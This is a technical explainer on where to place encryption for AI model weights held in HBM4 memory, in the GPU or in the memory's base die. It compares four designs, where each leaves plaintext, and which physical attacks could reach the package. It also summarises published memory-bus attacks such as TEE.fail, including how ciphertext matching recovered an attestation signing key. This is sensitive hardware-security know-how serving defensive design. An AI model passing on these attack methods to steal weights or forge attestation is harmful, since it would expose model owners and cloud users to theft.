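# Encrypting high-bandwidth memory in the HBM4 base die or in the GPU

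## How a GPU stores model weights in HBM, and what encryption would change

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory for processors that must read large amounts of data very quickly. Manufacturers stack several memory chips and place the stack beside the processor, inside the same package. The main use of HBM today is in AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. Many of these are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and these are stored in HBM while the model runs.

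NVIDIA's current GPUs store model weights unencrypted in HBM. Anyone who could read the memory chips, or the wires that lead to them, would have the model. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the owner has paid for months of engineering and a very large training run, while a competitor with a stolen copy can serve or fine-tune the model at negligible cost.

Encryption would make such a copy useless without the key. In HBM4, the newest generation of the memory, the encryption circuit could sit on either the GPU or the bottom chip of the memory stack. The circuit's location determines which wires carry readable data and which companies the model's owner has to trust.

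### The parts of an HBM stack

The memory chips in the stack are DRAM dies. A die is a single piece of silicon, and DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The base die, also called the logic die, sits beneath the DRAM dies and connects them to the GPU. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run from the base die up through the DRAM dies. The base die and the GPU sit side by side on a slab of silicon called the interposer. Signals travel between them through very fine wires in the interposer, which form the interposer link.

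A GPU package contains several HBM stacks. NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B100 has two processor dies with four stacks each, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*.

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. According to its announcement on Business Wire, each stack has 2,048 data pins that each move up to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s). The pins are divided into 32 independent channels of 64 pins, and each channel is split into two pseudo-channels. HBM3 had half as many pins and, at 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, delivered about 0.8 TB/s. The largest HBM4 stack holds 64 gigabytes in sixteen DRAM dies of 4 gigabytes each.

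Suppliers already run the pins faster than JEDEC's figure. Siemens' *HBM3e and HBM4* puts the top speed at 12.8 gigabits per second per pin, or about 3.3 TB/s per stack. According to NVIDIA, the Rubin GPU, Blackwell's successor, has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in stacks of twelve DRAM dies, with a peak bandwidth of 22 TB/s. If each die holds 3 gigabytes, the GPU has eight stacks, each running at roughly 2.75 TB/s. Any encryption circuit on this path has to keep up with these rates.

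A standard base die controls the input and output interfaces, manages the DRAM stack, and holds direct-access ports for diagnostics and maintenance, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM* explains. In normal operation, all reads and writes come from the memory controller, the circuit that turns them into DRAM commands. In standard HBM, that circuit is on the GPU rather than the base die.

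Before HBM4, memory makers typically built the base die in a DRAM process, which suits the capacitors that hold charge but is poorly suited to fast logic. For HBM4, most suppliers are switching to an advanced logic process, the kind processor designers already use, according to Electronic Design. An encryption engine is logic, so this change makes the base die a plausible place to put one. Customers can now specify their own circuits for the base die (custom HBM), and NVIDIA's NVHBM design of August 2026 moves the memory controller there.

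### One block of weights, from cache to cell and back

When an operator starts a model, software copies the weights from the host computer to the GPU. A processor's caches handle data in units called cache lines, which are often 128 bytes.

The block first enters the L2 cache, a fast memory on the GPU that all its compute units share. It then goes to the memory controller, which uses the address to work out the block's stack, channel, bank, row and column, and schedules the write among other waiting writes. The physical interface (PHY), a band of circuits on the GPU die, converts the bits into electrical signals and sends them across the interposer link to the base die. The base die drives the signals up the TSVs to the right DRAM die, which opens the row and stores each bit as charge in a cell.

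To read weights, the controller sends a read command and the DRAM die senses the charge in the row. The bits travel down the TSVs, through the base die and across the interposer link, then through the PHY and the controller to the L2 cache. The weights then go to the compute units, which multiply them by the data the model is processing.

The data is not encrypted anywhere on this route, so a probe on the interposer link, in the base die, on the TSVs or at the cells would read the same values that the L2 cache holds, apart from error-correction bits and the way the controller spreads addresses across channels. The spreading is probably a small obstacle. Jain and colleagues point out that common serving software, such as PyTorch and vLLM, places weights in large contiguous regions and reads them in a predictable order, so the raw bytes are enough to work out where one layer ends and the next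 begins.

How the GPU reads and writes data in this memory matters for the choice of encryption. During inference, when a finished model answers requests, the GPU loads the weights once and never modifies them, but it reads them on every forward pass (each run of data through the model). Other data in the same memory changes constantly. The largest part of it is usually the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far.

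### What encryption, authentication and replay protection each do

The usual cipher for memory is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. It is a block cipher that uses a secret key to turn 16 bytes of plaintext into 16 bytes of ciphertext, and the same key to turn them back. The 128-byte line contains eight of these blocks. At 2 TB/s, a single stack requires encrypting or decrypting about 128 billion blocks per second.

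AES by itself is deterministic, so the same 16 bytes under the same key always give the same ciphertext. Repeated 16-byte blocks in memory would show up as repeated ciphertext. Engineers avoid this by using AES in a mode that adds another input, and two modes are most common in memory encryption.

XTS mode mixes in the address. With P for the plaintext, C for the ciphertext and ⊕ for exclusive-or (a bitwise operation that gives 1 where two bits differ), the rule is

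C = AES(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where T, the tweak, depends on the block's address and a second key. The same value at two addresses now looks different. XTS needs no extra storage, since the engine can always recompute T. But it remains deterministic at any one address: if the same ciphertext appears there on two occasions, an observer learns that the same plaintext was there both times. For weights that never change, this gives away next to nothing. For a KV cache it can reveal when a value returns, and an attacker who can get chosen values written to an address could compare the resulting ciphertexts with a secret one.

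Counter mode removes that leak by mixing in a number that changes with every write:

C = P ⊕ AES(address, counter)

The AES output serves as a one-time pad. If the engine already has the counter, it can compute the pad while the data is still on its way from the DRAM, which hides much of the delay. However, each block of memory needs a counter, and a counter value must never repeat for the same address and key. If one does, the two pads are identical and cancel out, so the exclusive-or of the two ciphertexts equals the exclusive-or of the two plaintexts.

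Neither counter mode nor XTS detects tampering. In counter mode, an attacker who flips one bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of plaintext, and so can alter a weight without reading it. In XTS, the change scrambles a whole 16-byte block of plaintext, but the processor still accepts the result as data. A message authentication code can detect tampering. It is a short tag that the writer computes with a secret key from the ciphertext and preferably also the address. The reader recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. AES-GCM, the mode NVIDIA uses on its external links, combines counter mode with such a tag.

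A plain authentication code does not stop replay attacks. An attacker records a block and its tag, waits until the processor has written newer data to that address, and then puts the old pair back. The tag still verifies because the processor generated it for that block at that address, and the pair contains nothing to indicate that it is out of date.

A link between two chips can be protected against replayed messages with little overhead. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the method for the connection between CPU and GPU. Each end counts the messages, and the receiver decrypts with its own count instead of one that the sender supplies. When a message is repeated, the receiver's count has already advanced, so the message's authentication tag doesn't verify.

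Stored data is harder to protect against replay, because the processor reads addresses in any order and each address has its own write history. The processor would need a trustworthy record of the latest counter for every block. There are too many counters to keep on the processor, and if they are in DRAM, an attacker can replay them too. The classic solution is an integrity tree, in which each level of counters authenticates the level below and only the root, the top value, stays on the processor. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) reports that SGX, an Intel technology for protected memory regions, set aside 25% of the protected memory for counters, tags and the tree.

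How much replay protection a GPU needs depends on the data. If the processor picks a new key at every start and loads the weights only once, an attacker has no earlier version under that key to restore, except whatever data occupied the same addresses before. The KV cache has many earlier versions that an attacker could restore.

### What shipping processors encrypt today

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation (the H100), including in Blackwell. Confidential computing means running work in a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot look into. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all data entering or leaving the GPU is encrypted with 256-bit AES-GCM. On Blackwell this includes data sent over NVLink, the connection between GPUs, which Hopper left unencrypted.

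When encrypted weights reach the GPU, engines on the GPU decrypt them and store them in HBM as plaintext, as Yang and Jog describe. From then on, the GPU protects the weights by controlling who may read the memory. Jain and colleagues report that this is true of both Hopper and Blackwell, and that someone who probes the hardware or gets around the firmware could still recover the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights as "protected" in GPU memory, which is consistent with this account because access control is also a form of protection.

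The omission is deliberate, because NVIDIA does not intend the feature to stop sophisticated physical attacks. The usual reason, given in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), is that opening the package to probe the HBM is difficult and will probably destroy the chip. The paper reconstructs much of the system through experiments on H100s, but it assumes this without testing it.

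A processor needs plaintext in its compute units and caches, but not necessarily in its memory. In the server CPUs that Gu and colleagues describe, an AES engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to DRAM and decrypts it on the way back. Their statement that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's device memory before the GPU can process them is true of NVIDIA's design, but not of every possible design. Jain and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access prohibitively, but they give no measurement.

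*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) conflicts with the other sources on Blackwell. It states that the H100's HBM has no protection but that the B100 introduces HBM encryption. The paper includes no B100 tests, because no cloud provider offered one in confidential mode at the time. NVIDIA's white paper, updated for Blackwell in August 2025, presents NVLink encryption as new and describes no encryption of HBM. One ambiguous sentence in the white paper mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may be the source of the claim. The 2026 papers make it much more likely that Blackwell stores data in HBM as plaintext.

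Less public information is available about Rubin. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing that secures data "at rest, in transit, and in use", and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states" across a rack of 72 GPUs. Access control like Hopper's would satisfy both descriptions. VentureBeat reports that the Rubin rack encrypts "every bus", which taken literally would include the interposer link, but the domains it names are the CPU, the GPU and NVLink. None of these sources mentions encryption of HBM contents, which NVIDIA would have good reason to advertise. It is safer to assume that Rubin keeps weights in plaintext, as its predecessors do.

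Intel's Xeon Max, a server CPU with 64 gigabytes of an older HBM generation in its package, may be a precedent for encrypting HBM from the processor side, but Intel's overview of the chip does not establish this. The overview (Intel, 2022) lists Total Memory Encryption (TME), with 128 keys, among the chip's features. TME uses AES-XTS, and the processor generates the main key and never exposes it to software, as Intel (2025) specifies for a recent laptop chip. However, according to the 2022 overview, neither SGX nor the multi-key form of TME is supported when the Xeon Max runs on HBM alone or uses HBM as a cache for ordinary memory. The overview does not specify whether single-key TME covers the HBM in those modes, or what happens in the third mode, where software sees HBM and ordinary memory side by side.

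For most cloud customers, access control inside a sealed package may well be enough. Models whose theft would be dangerous need stronger protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a recommendation from the research organisation RAND that the protected environment should also withstand physical attacks at RAND's two highest security levels. The top level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to protect against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Plaintext weights in HBM are hard to protect against such an attacker, and a designer who wants to encrypt them must decide which die should hold the encryption circuit and the key.

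## Four ways to arrange the encryption, and what each leaves readable

"Encryption in the base die" can mean three designs. The base die might decrypt data that the GPU encrypted for the trip across the interposer, it might encrypt data for storage in the DRAM dies, or it might do both. Micron announced that customers could customise the base die of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, but did not indicate which of these designs they might use. Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* lists "custom ECC and/or security algorithms" only as one of many possible uses.

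The alternative is to encrypt on the GPU and have the base die pass the ciphertext along. That makes four designs, and following one 64-byte block of weights, P, is enough to distinguish them. P is four AES blocks, or half of a 128-byte cache line. The designs use up to three keys. G exists only in the GPU, L is shared by the GPU and the base die, and B is the base die's own key for storage. E(G, P) is the ciphertext of P under G, and likewise for the other keys.

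### One block through each design

In GPU-side encryption, the GPU encrypts every block before it leaves the die, and only the GPU has the key. The block is plaintext, P, in the L2 cache. An engine between the cache and the PHY encrypts it to E(G, P), which then crosses the interposer link. The base die doesn't need a key. It sends the 64 bytes up the TSVs like any other data, and the cells store E(G, P). When the GPU needs the weights again, the same ciphertext comes back down and the GPU decrypts it to recover P.

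Intel's Total Memory Encryption already works this way between a CPU and its DRAM, as do most research designs for protected AI accelerators. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which the accelerator encrypts each block in counter mode. The paper treats everything outside the accelerator chip as untrusted, including the memory and the wires to it.

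Compute Express Link (CXL), an industry standard for attaching memory and accelerators to a processor, calls the same arrangement initiator-based encryption. The CXL Consortium's *Compliance chapter additions for TSP* (2024), a set of tests for memory devices, includes one for this case. In that test, the host switches off all encryption in the memory device, encrypts a known pattern itself, writes it, reads it back and decrypts it.

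Link encryption protects data only while it travels between the two dies. The GPU sends E(L, P) across the interposer link. The base die, which also has L, decrypts the block and drives P up the TSVs to the cells, which store it. On a read, the base die encrypts P again, normally with a fresh counter value, so the same weights produce different bits on the link each time.

In the patent application *Encrypted memory*, Glew, Gerrity and Tegreene (2013) proposed link encryption between a processor and a memory stack made of several DRAM chips and a logic chip, which is essentially the layout of HBM. They call it channel encryption and define it as having cryptographic logic at both ends, whereas in storage encryption the memory has none. Their logic chip may store the data unencrypted. CXL also has link encryption, which a CXL Consortium presentation (2021) specifies as AES-GCM with 256-bit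 keys and a 96-bit authentication tag. The device first proves its identity, and the key exchange builds on that proof.

Glew and colleagues argue that link encryption can be simpler than storage encryption because nobody has to decrypt the same ciphertext again later. Exclusive-or with a pseudo-random stream might be enough. This argument is weak for model weights, because the GPU fetches the same weights over the link on every forward pass, and an attacker who records them once can keep trying to decrypt the recording for as long as the model is worth stealing. A link cipher for weights should therefore be as strong as a storage cipher.

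In base-die storage encryption, the GPU sends P across the interposer link in plaintext, as it would without encryption. An engine in the base die computes E(B, P), and only this ciphertext travels up the TSVs and into the cells. On a read, the base die decrypts the block and sends P back to the GPU.

The advantage of this arrangement is that the processor needs no changes. i-NVMM, a research design for non-volatile memory from North Carolina State University, had a self-contained encryption engine in the memory module and, according to NC State (2011), would work with different processors without changes to any of them. Marvell's Structera X, a commercial controller chip that sits between a CXL link and ordinary DRAM modules, takes a similar approach and offers AES-XTS encryption with 256-bit keys. In CXL terminology, this is target-based encryption. The CXL Consortium's tests allow the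 host to supply the storage key or to ask the memory device for a random one. If the GPU supplied B, it would also hold a copy, and B would have to travel to the base die over some protected path.

Link plus storage encryption puts both engines in the base die. The GPU sends E(L, P), and the base die recovers P, immediately computes E(B, P), and stores the result. P exists outside the GPU only on the short stretch of circuitry between the two engines, but every block that the GPU reads or writes passes through it. Glew and colleagues also mention this variant, in which their logic chip can encrypt the data for storage after decrypting what came over the channel. A CXL system that turned on both link encryption and target-based encryption would have the same structure.

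The table below shows what the block looks like in each place. The interposer link carries whatever leaves the GPU, so the two share a column.

| Design | GPU output and interposer link | Inside the base die | TSVs | DRAM cells | Dies that hold a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption (as on Blackwell) | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext | None |
| GPU-side encryption | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | GPU (G) |
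| Link encryption | Ciphertext | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext | GPU and base die (L) |
| Base-die storage encryption | Plaintext | Plaintext up to the engine | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Base die (B) |
| Link plus storage encryption | Ciphertext | Plaintext between the engines | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | GPU (L), base die (L and B) |

### The interposer link or the DRAM dies

Link encryption protects data from probes on the interposer but leaves it readable in the DRAM dies. Base-die storage encryption does the reverse, protecting the stored data but leaving it readable on the interposer link. A data sheet could describe either as "HBM encryption in the base die", so a buyer would have to ask which one it was.

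Base-die storage encryption leaves a large exposure because the weights cross the link to the GPU in plaintext on every forward pass. At the HBM4 standard's 2 TB/s, the GPU can read all 64 gigabytes of the largest stack in about 32 milliseconds, and a probe that recorded the whole link during that read would capture all of it. This estimate doesn't account for how hard such a probe would be to build.

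i-NVMM shows what memory-side storage encryption is good at. Its purpose was to protect the contents of a computer that someone steals or finds switched off. Yan Solihin, one of its designers, said that the data was safe unless someone got at the computer while its owner was using it. The design even left 22 percent of the memory unencrypted until power-down. An AI accelerator in a data centre runs nearly all the time, so the protected state would be the unusual one.

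Link plus storage encryption closes both gaps but leaves the data readable in the base die, which handles every block in plaintext and holds both keys. According to a Linux Plumbers Conference presentation about traffic between processors and devices, when each pair of neighbours on a path encrypts separately, every point on the path has access to the plaintext, and the data's owner has to trust all of them.

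GPU-side encryption leaves no plaintext outside the GPU. It keeps data encrypted everywhere the other designs do, and also inside the base die. Encrypting in the base die therefore can't keep the weights more confidential, and even the best such design leaves them readable in one more place, the base die itself. That difference matters if an attacker can get into the base die or has influence over the company that makes it.

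A similar choice arises in CXL. The CXL Consortium's *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024) assumes that the memory device connects directly to the processor, with no attacker in between. For memory across a switched network, it notes that the initiator may have to do the encryption to keep intermediaries out of the trusted computing base (every component whose failure or malice would break the security claim). Like a switch in that network, the base die sits between the GPU, where the weights originate, and the DRAM cells.

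### Hard cases

An attacker might remove a whole stack from the package. DRAM keeps its contents for some time after losing power, and *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) cites attacks in which someone moved a DRAM to their own machine and read it there. Whether anyone could do this with an HBM stack is a separate question. If they could, GPU-side encryption would leave them with ciphertext and no key in the stack, while link encryption would leave them with plaintext in the cells. The base die might reject commands from an unknown device, but the attacker could try to bypass it.

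With base-die storage encryption, the cells in a stolen stack hold ciphertext, but this protects the weights only if the key, B, is gone, because the stack includes the base die. If the base die still has B when the attacker powers it up, and answers ordinary read commands, it will decrypt the weights for the attacker just as it did for the GPU. The designer can prevent this by keeping B in circuitry that loses it when the power fails and by generating a new random key at each start.

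A CXL Consortium test checks for this behaviour. The host requests a random key from the memory device, writes a known pattern, and instructs the device to clear the key. It then requests another random key with the same input, and the old pattern must still be unreadable. With link plus storage encryption, the base die could also refuse any reader that cannot prove it is the original GPU. An attacker who cut the DRAM dies away from the base die would get only ciphertext from either design.

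Under link encryption, any diagnostic port on the base die that reaches the DRAM dies returns plaintext. Under storage encryption, a port on the DRAM side of the engine returns the ciphertext E(B, P), while a port on the GPU side returns the plaintext P, because the engine decrypts whatever it fetches. So even if the DRAM contents are encrypted, the designer has to specify where each port connects before anyone can tell whether it exposes plaintext.

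Suppose someone swapped the base die that the GPU's designer expected for a different one before assembly. Under GPU-side encryption, the false die receives E(G, P) and learns nothing about the values. Under base-die storage encryption, it receives P on the first write without having to break any encryption. It can then store the weights in plaintext, or encrypt them properly and keep a copy, and the GPU would not detect either.

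With link encryption, alone or combined with storage encryption, whether a substitute base die gets the weights depends on how the GPU shares L. If the GPU agrees on a key with any die that responds, the substitute gets the weights. If the GPU first requires the die to prove its identity, a substitute without the right credentials gets nothing. But a genuine die with a hidden fault or a back door would also pass this check, so authentication reduces the need to trust the base die without removing it.

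NVHBM puts the memory controller in the base die, which changes what "encryption in the memory controller" means. Engineers often use this phrase, and on a conventional processor it means encryption on the processor. For ordinary DRAM, Synopsys' *Securing Every Memory Path* recommends placing the encryption engine inside the controller, close to the PHY. If that controller and its engine moved to the base die, the phrase would still apply, but the design would be base-die storage encryption, with plaintext on the interposer link.

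The encryption engine can stay in the GPU, however, even if the memory controller moves to the base die. Rambus' *IME-IP-340 Inline Memory Encryption Engine* sits between the processor's logic and its memory controller, so the controller handles only ciphertext. For systems built from several dies, Synopsys also proposes encrypting data before it leaves the processing die for the memory dies. A GPU with such an engine would still have GPU-side encryption, because that depends on where the engine and the key are. The GPU would no longer have the bank and row of each block, but the cipher does not need them. In XTS mode, for instance, the tweak only has to be the same on the write and on the read, so the engine can use the address that the GPU itself uses for the block.

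In the hardest case, both dies hold the same key, K. The GPU sends E(K, P), and the base die stores it as received, without decrypting it. In normal operation, no plaintext appears outside the GPU, and the data at every point on the route is in the same form as under GPU-side encryption. But because the base die has K, it could decrypt any block at any time.

This is close to *InvisiMem* (Aga and Narayanasamy, 2017), a proposed stacked memory whose logic layer, the counterpart of the base die, is part of the trusted computing base. A patent on a similar design, *Trusted computing system with enhanced memory*, describes how a 64-byte block is written and read. The processor divides the block into four 16-byte pieces and combines each with its own pad, which it computes from a data key and a counter. It encrypts the address under a second key and attaches authentication tags. The logic layer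 checks the tags, decrypts the address, and writes the still-encrypted data to DRAM with the tag and the counter value. On a read, the logic layer encrypts the stored ciphertext again under a third key before sending it back, and the processor removes both layers of encryption.

The logic layer never decrypts the data in either direction, but it holds the data key because it needs the key to check tags. The last step in computing a tag mixes in the pad of the block's first piece, so the logic layer has to compute that pad. XORing the pad with the first 16 bytes of ciphertext would give it the first 16 bytes of plaintext, and it can compute the other three pads with the same key. This is consistent with the patent's threat model, which trusts the logic layer but not the DRAM layers above it. By the definitions used here, however, the design is not GPU-side encryption, because a key that can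 decrypt the data exists outside the GPU. Classifying a design therefore requires knowing where the keys are held as well as where plaintext appears.

A designer could also build ordinary link plus storage encryption with a single key, making L and B the same. Data would be readable in the same places as with separate keys, but anyone who extracted the key from either die could decrypt both a recording of the link and the contents of the cells. In counter mode, the two uses would also need separate ranges of counter values so that no pad is reused.

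### Altered data and visible addresses

An attacker who cannot read the weights may still be able to change them. Under GPU-side encryption without authentication tags, a hostile base die cannot read P but can return garbage in its place. Under link encryption with AES-GCM, the GPU detects changes to a block on the interposer but not changes to the same block in the DRAM cells, because the base die fetches the altered plaintext, encrypts it and attaches a valid tag.

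The two properties can also have different keys in different places. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) leaves the processor's existing memory encryption unchanged and adds a small circuit on the memory side that helps protect the authentication tags in transit. The processor masks each tag before sending it. The memory-side circuit removes the mask and stores the tag without checking it, since only the processor verifies tags. The memory side does check an encrypted checksum on each write, so it can detect a mismatched address or altered data before the write takes place. The memory side therefore holds a key, but that key cannot decrypt the data. A base die with such a key would still count as part of a GPU-side design, unlike the logic layer in the InvisiMem patent.

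A memory needs a block's address to fetch it. In standard HBM, the GPU sends addresses to the base die in row and column commands, on separate wires from the data. All four designs, as defined, encrypt the data but leave those commands readable. CXL's link encryption similarly authenticates the headers of certain packets without encrypting them, according to the CXL Consortium's presentation. The design in the InvisiMem patent encrypts addresses on the bus with a separate key, which works only because the logic layer can decrypt them.

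Under GPU-side encryption, the same ciphertext also crosses the link each time the GPU reads a given block of weights. Glew and colleagues call this repetition a substantial limitation of storage encryption, though it is a mild one for unchanging weights. Their application's remedy is to run link encryption over data that the processor has already encrypted for storage. The base die would remove the outer layer, leaving E(G, P), so the weights would remain unreadable everywhere outside the GPU.

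## What an attacker could reach inside the GPU package

The risk from plaintext in each of these designs depends on who could reach it. In a finished GPU package, the interposer sits on a larger substrate, which is soldered to a circuit board. A heat spreader or cold plate covers the top. None of the wires between the GPU and the DRAM dies come to the surface.

The timing of an attack also matters, because the weights are in the package only while the GPU has power and a model is loaded. DRAM loses its contents soon after the power is cut. An attacker who intercepts a new GPU on its way to the customer finds no weights in it and would have to plant something that works later. If the attacker instead gets hold of a loaded GPU, the weights are there to reach, but the chip must be kept running while it is opened.

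### Getting to each part

The estimates of difficulty here are inferences from how such packages are built, not results of published attacks on them.

The interposer link runs through thin metal layers in the interposer. The dies and the filler between them cover the wires from above, and the interposer's silicon and the substrate cover them from below. The wires are a few millimetres long and at most a few micrometres wide. To probe them, an attacker would have to get through the material on one side without breaking the wires. The GPU would have to stay powered during the attack, giving off around a kilowatt of heat or more. Even a good contact adds electrical load that the wires weren't designed for, so the link might stop working. Most attempts would probably destroy the GPU. The attacker would also have to take the GPU out of its server, which the operator should notice.

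The link is easier to reach before delivery, while a factory is building the interposer and mounting the dies on it. A standard interposer contains wires but no transistors, so a tap would need an added circuit, a power supply, and some way to store or send what it collects. The tap could be slow, because the same weights cross the link on every forward pass and it could copy a small part of them each time. At one megabyte per second, it would copy the 36 gigabytes in a twelve-die Rubin stack in ten hours.

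The base die lies between the interposer and as many as sixteen DRAM dies. To touch its circuits, an attacker has to remove the interposer or the DRAM dies, which disconnects the stack. If the package's designer connects the HBM's diagnostic ports to outside contacts, someone with access to the circuit board might be able to use them without opening the package. An H100 in confidential mode disables JTAG, a common debugging port, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the mode. That protects the GPU's own debugging path, but a buyer would have to ask separately about the HBM's ports.

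The base die is probably the best place in the stack to hide a circuit before delivery. It has power, handles every read and write, and from HBM4 on is mostly made in a process suited to logic. Whether a manufacturer could or would add one is more a question of trust in suppliers than of physical access.

The TSVs are the hardest part for an outsider to reach, because they run through the silicon itself and prying two dies apart breaks the connection between them. A circuit built into the stack would have better access. Signals for the upper DRAM dies pass through the lower ones, so an altered die near the bottom might be able to pick up data on its way to the dies above. But logic made in a DRAM process performs poorly, which limits what such a circuit could do.

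The DRAM dies hold the weights even when no data is moving. If a thief cuts the power to a running machine, the link stops carrying data immediately, but the memory cells keep their charge for a while. Moving an HBM stack to another machine is harder than moving an ordinary memory module, because the stack is attached by thousands of tiny solder joints instead of a socket. Melting those joints also heats the cells, which makes their charge leak away faster.

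The thief might also leave the stack in place and try to read it through the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 uses a lock to defend against this. Switching the confidential mode on or off resets the GPU, and during the reset the lock blocks access to the memory until firmware has erased it. The lock doesn't help if the attacker finds a way to send commands directly to the stack.

Taking a chip apart in a laboratory is therefore a better way to steal permanent secrets than to steal weights. An attacker with several chips can destroy them one after another to learn a circuit's layout or read a key that the factory wrote into the chip, but the weights disappear before this work begins. The risk to permanent keys is another reason for a designer to generate new memory keys at each start.

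The GPU die is exposed too. Its back faces the cooler, and failure-analysis laboratories can use infrared light to see through the back of a die and observe its transistors switching. This is harder to do with the base die because the DRAM dies sit on top of it. But moving the encryption to the base die would not remove the plaintext weights from the GPU, which needs them in every design.

### The attacks on server memory in 2025

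In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server memory that used cheap equipment. A server's main memory is on modules called DIMMs, which plug into sockets on the motherboard. In each attack, the researchers put a small circuit board between a module and its socket. The board is also called an interposer, but "adapter board" is clearer because a GPU package contains an unrelated silicon interposer.

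The targets were SGX and TDX on Intel's server processors and SEV-SNP on AMD's. All three are confidential-computing features that encrypt data sent to the DIMMs, and TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

For Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an adapter board for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the board manipulates electrical signals so that several memory addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker can then use an address they control to reach ciphertext in someone else's protected memory. SecurityWeek reported that the same team had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment, in an attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, which did not stop Battering RAM.

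WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records traffic on the memory bus. Its equipment, including the logic analyser, cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The team slowed the traffic down to capture it, SecurityWeek reported.

Battering RAM and WireTap targeted servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) then extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer generation. It describes an adapter board built for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

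None of these attacks broke AES. The processors encrypt their memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract a secret signing key. The signing software fills a table with values that anyone can calculate, then looks up entries in an order that depends on the secret key. The researchers recorded the table's ciphertext, matched each later lookup to an entry, and recovered the key from a single signature.

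That key belonged to Intel's attestation system, which a processor uses to prove its identity and what software it is running. With it, the researchers could sign attestation reports for software that ran without any protection. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running GPU workloads unprotected. An owner who relied on such reports to release weights would be sending them to an unprotected machine. The thief would not need to touch the GPU package, so encrypting its HBM would not prevent the theft.

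Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it could not change the encryption engine of existing processors through a microcode update.

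A hardware fix is possible but would be expensive. The older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, which defeated this class of attack. Intel dropped this on servers when it increased the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026. Some services have instead begun to check that a machine is in a known, physically secure data centre.

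The vendors' threat models do not fully match. NVIDIA's H100 white paper sets the goal that adapter boards on buses such as PCIe and DDR "cannot leak data or code", but excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers to encrypt data in the host's memory, yet Intel and AMD do not claim to stop these adapter boards.

### How well the comparison with HBM holds

The attacks were cheap largely because DIMMs have sockets. Someone can remove a module, insert the board, and restart the server without damaging anything. KU Leuven says that data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance agencies, among others, might get that kind of access, and that the attack leaves no trace. HBM has no socket and its wires never leave the package, so the prices of $50 and $1,000 don't indicate what it would cost to tap an HBM link.

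TEE.fail also needed to record very little data. Intel requires at least eight DIMMs for SGX and TDX, which gives sixteen DDR5 channels, and the board could observe only one. The researchers controlled the operating system, so they could place the data they wanted on that channel. Because a key is small, this is enough to steal one.

A model is much larger. If Rubin has eight stacks with 32 channels each, its 288 gigabytes are divided among 256 channels, or a little over 1 gigabyte per channel. An attacker who tapped one channel would see about 0.4 percent of the stored data, assuming the GPU spreads it evenly. To copy the whole model, the attacker would have to tap every channel or control where software puts the weights.

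HBM is an easier target than server memory in another respect, because today's GPUs don't encrypt it. A successful HBM tap would expose the weights in plaintext, whereas the DIMM attacks had to get around encryption. WireTap and TEE.fail matched repeated ciphertexts, and Battering RAM redirected memory addresses.

Chuang and colleagues point out that people who relied on server protections had often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. The estimated cost turned out to be too high by a factor of more than a hundred, and claims that HBM is out of reach could turn out to be wrong too. But the price fell because of sockets and a second-hand market for instruments that can record a standard bus, and neither helps much with wires buried under a GPU. All three attacks were on DIMMs, so they are weak evidence that HBM probing is feasible.

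They are stronger evidence about how to design the encryption if someone adds it. They show that the repeated ciphertexts of AES-XTS are a practical weakness for data that changes, such as a KV cache. Secret keys should also stay out of DRAM. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* recommends keeping them in memory on the processor die, where external buses cannot reach them.

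### The case for relying on the package

The same article calls probing HBM directly impractical, but says designers should assume an attacker can observe the connections between chips. It makes this point in half a sentence and gives no experiment or cost estimate. Gu and colleagues made a similar assumption in their study of the H100. Yang and Jog's LÆGIS design also relies on secure HBM.

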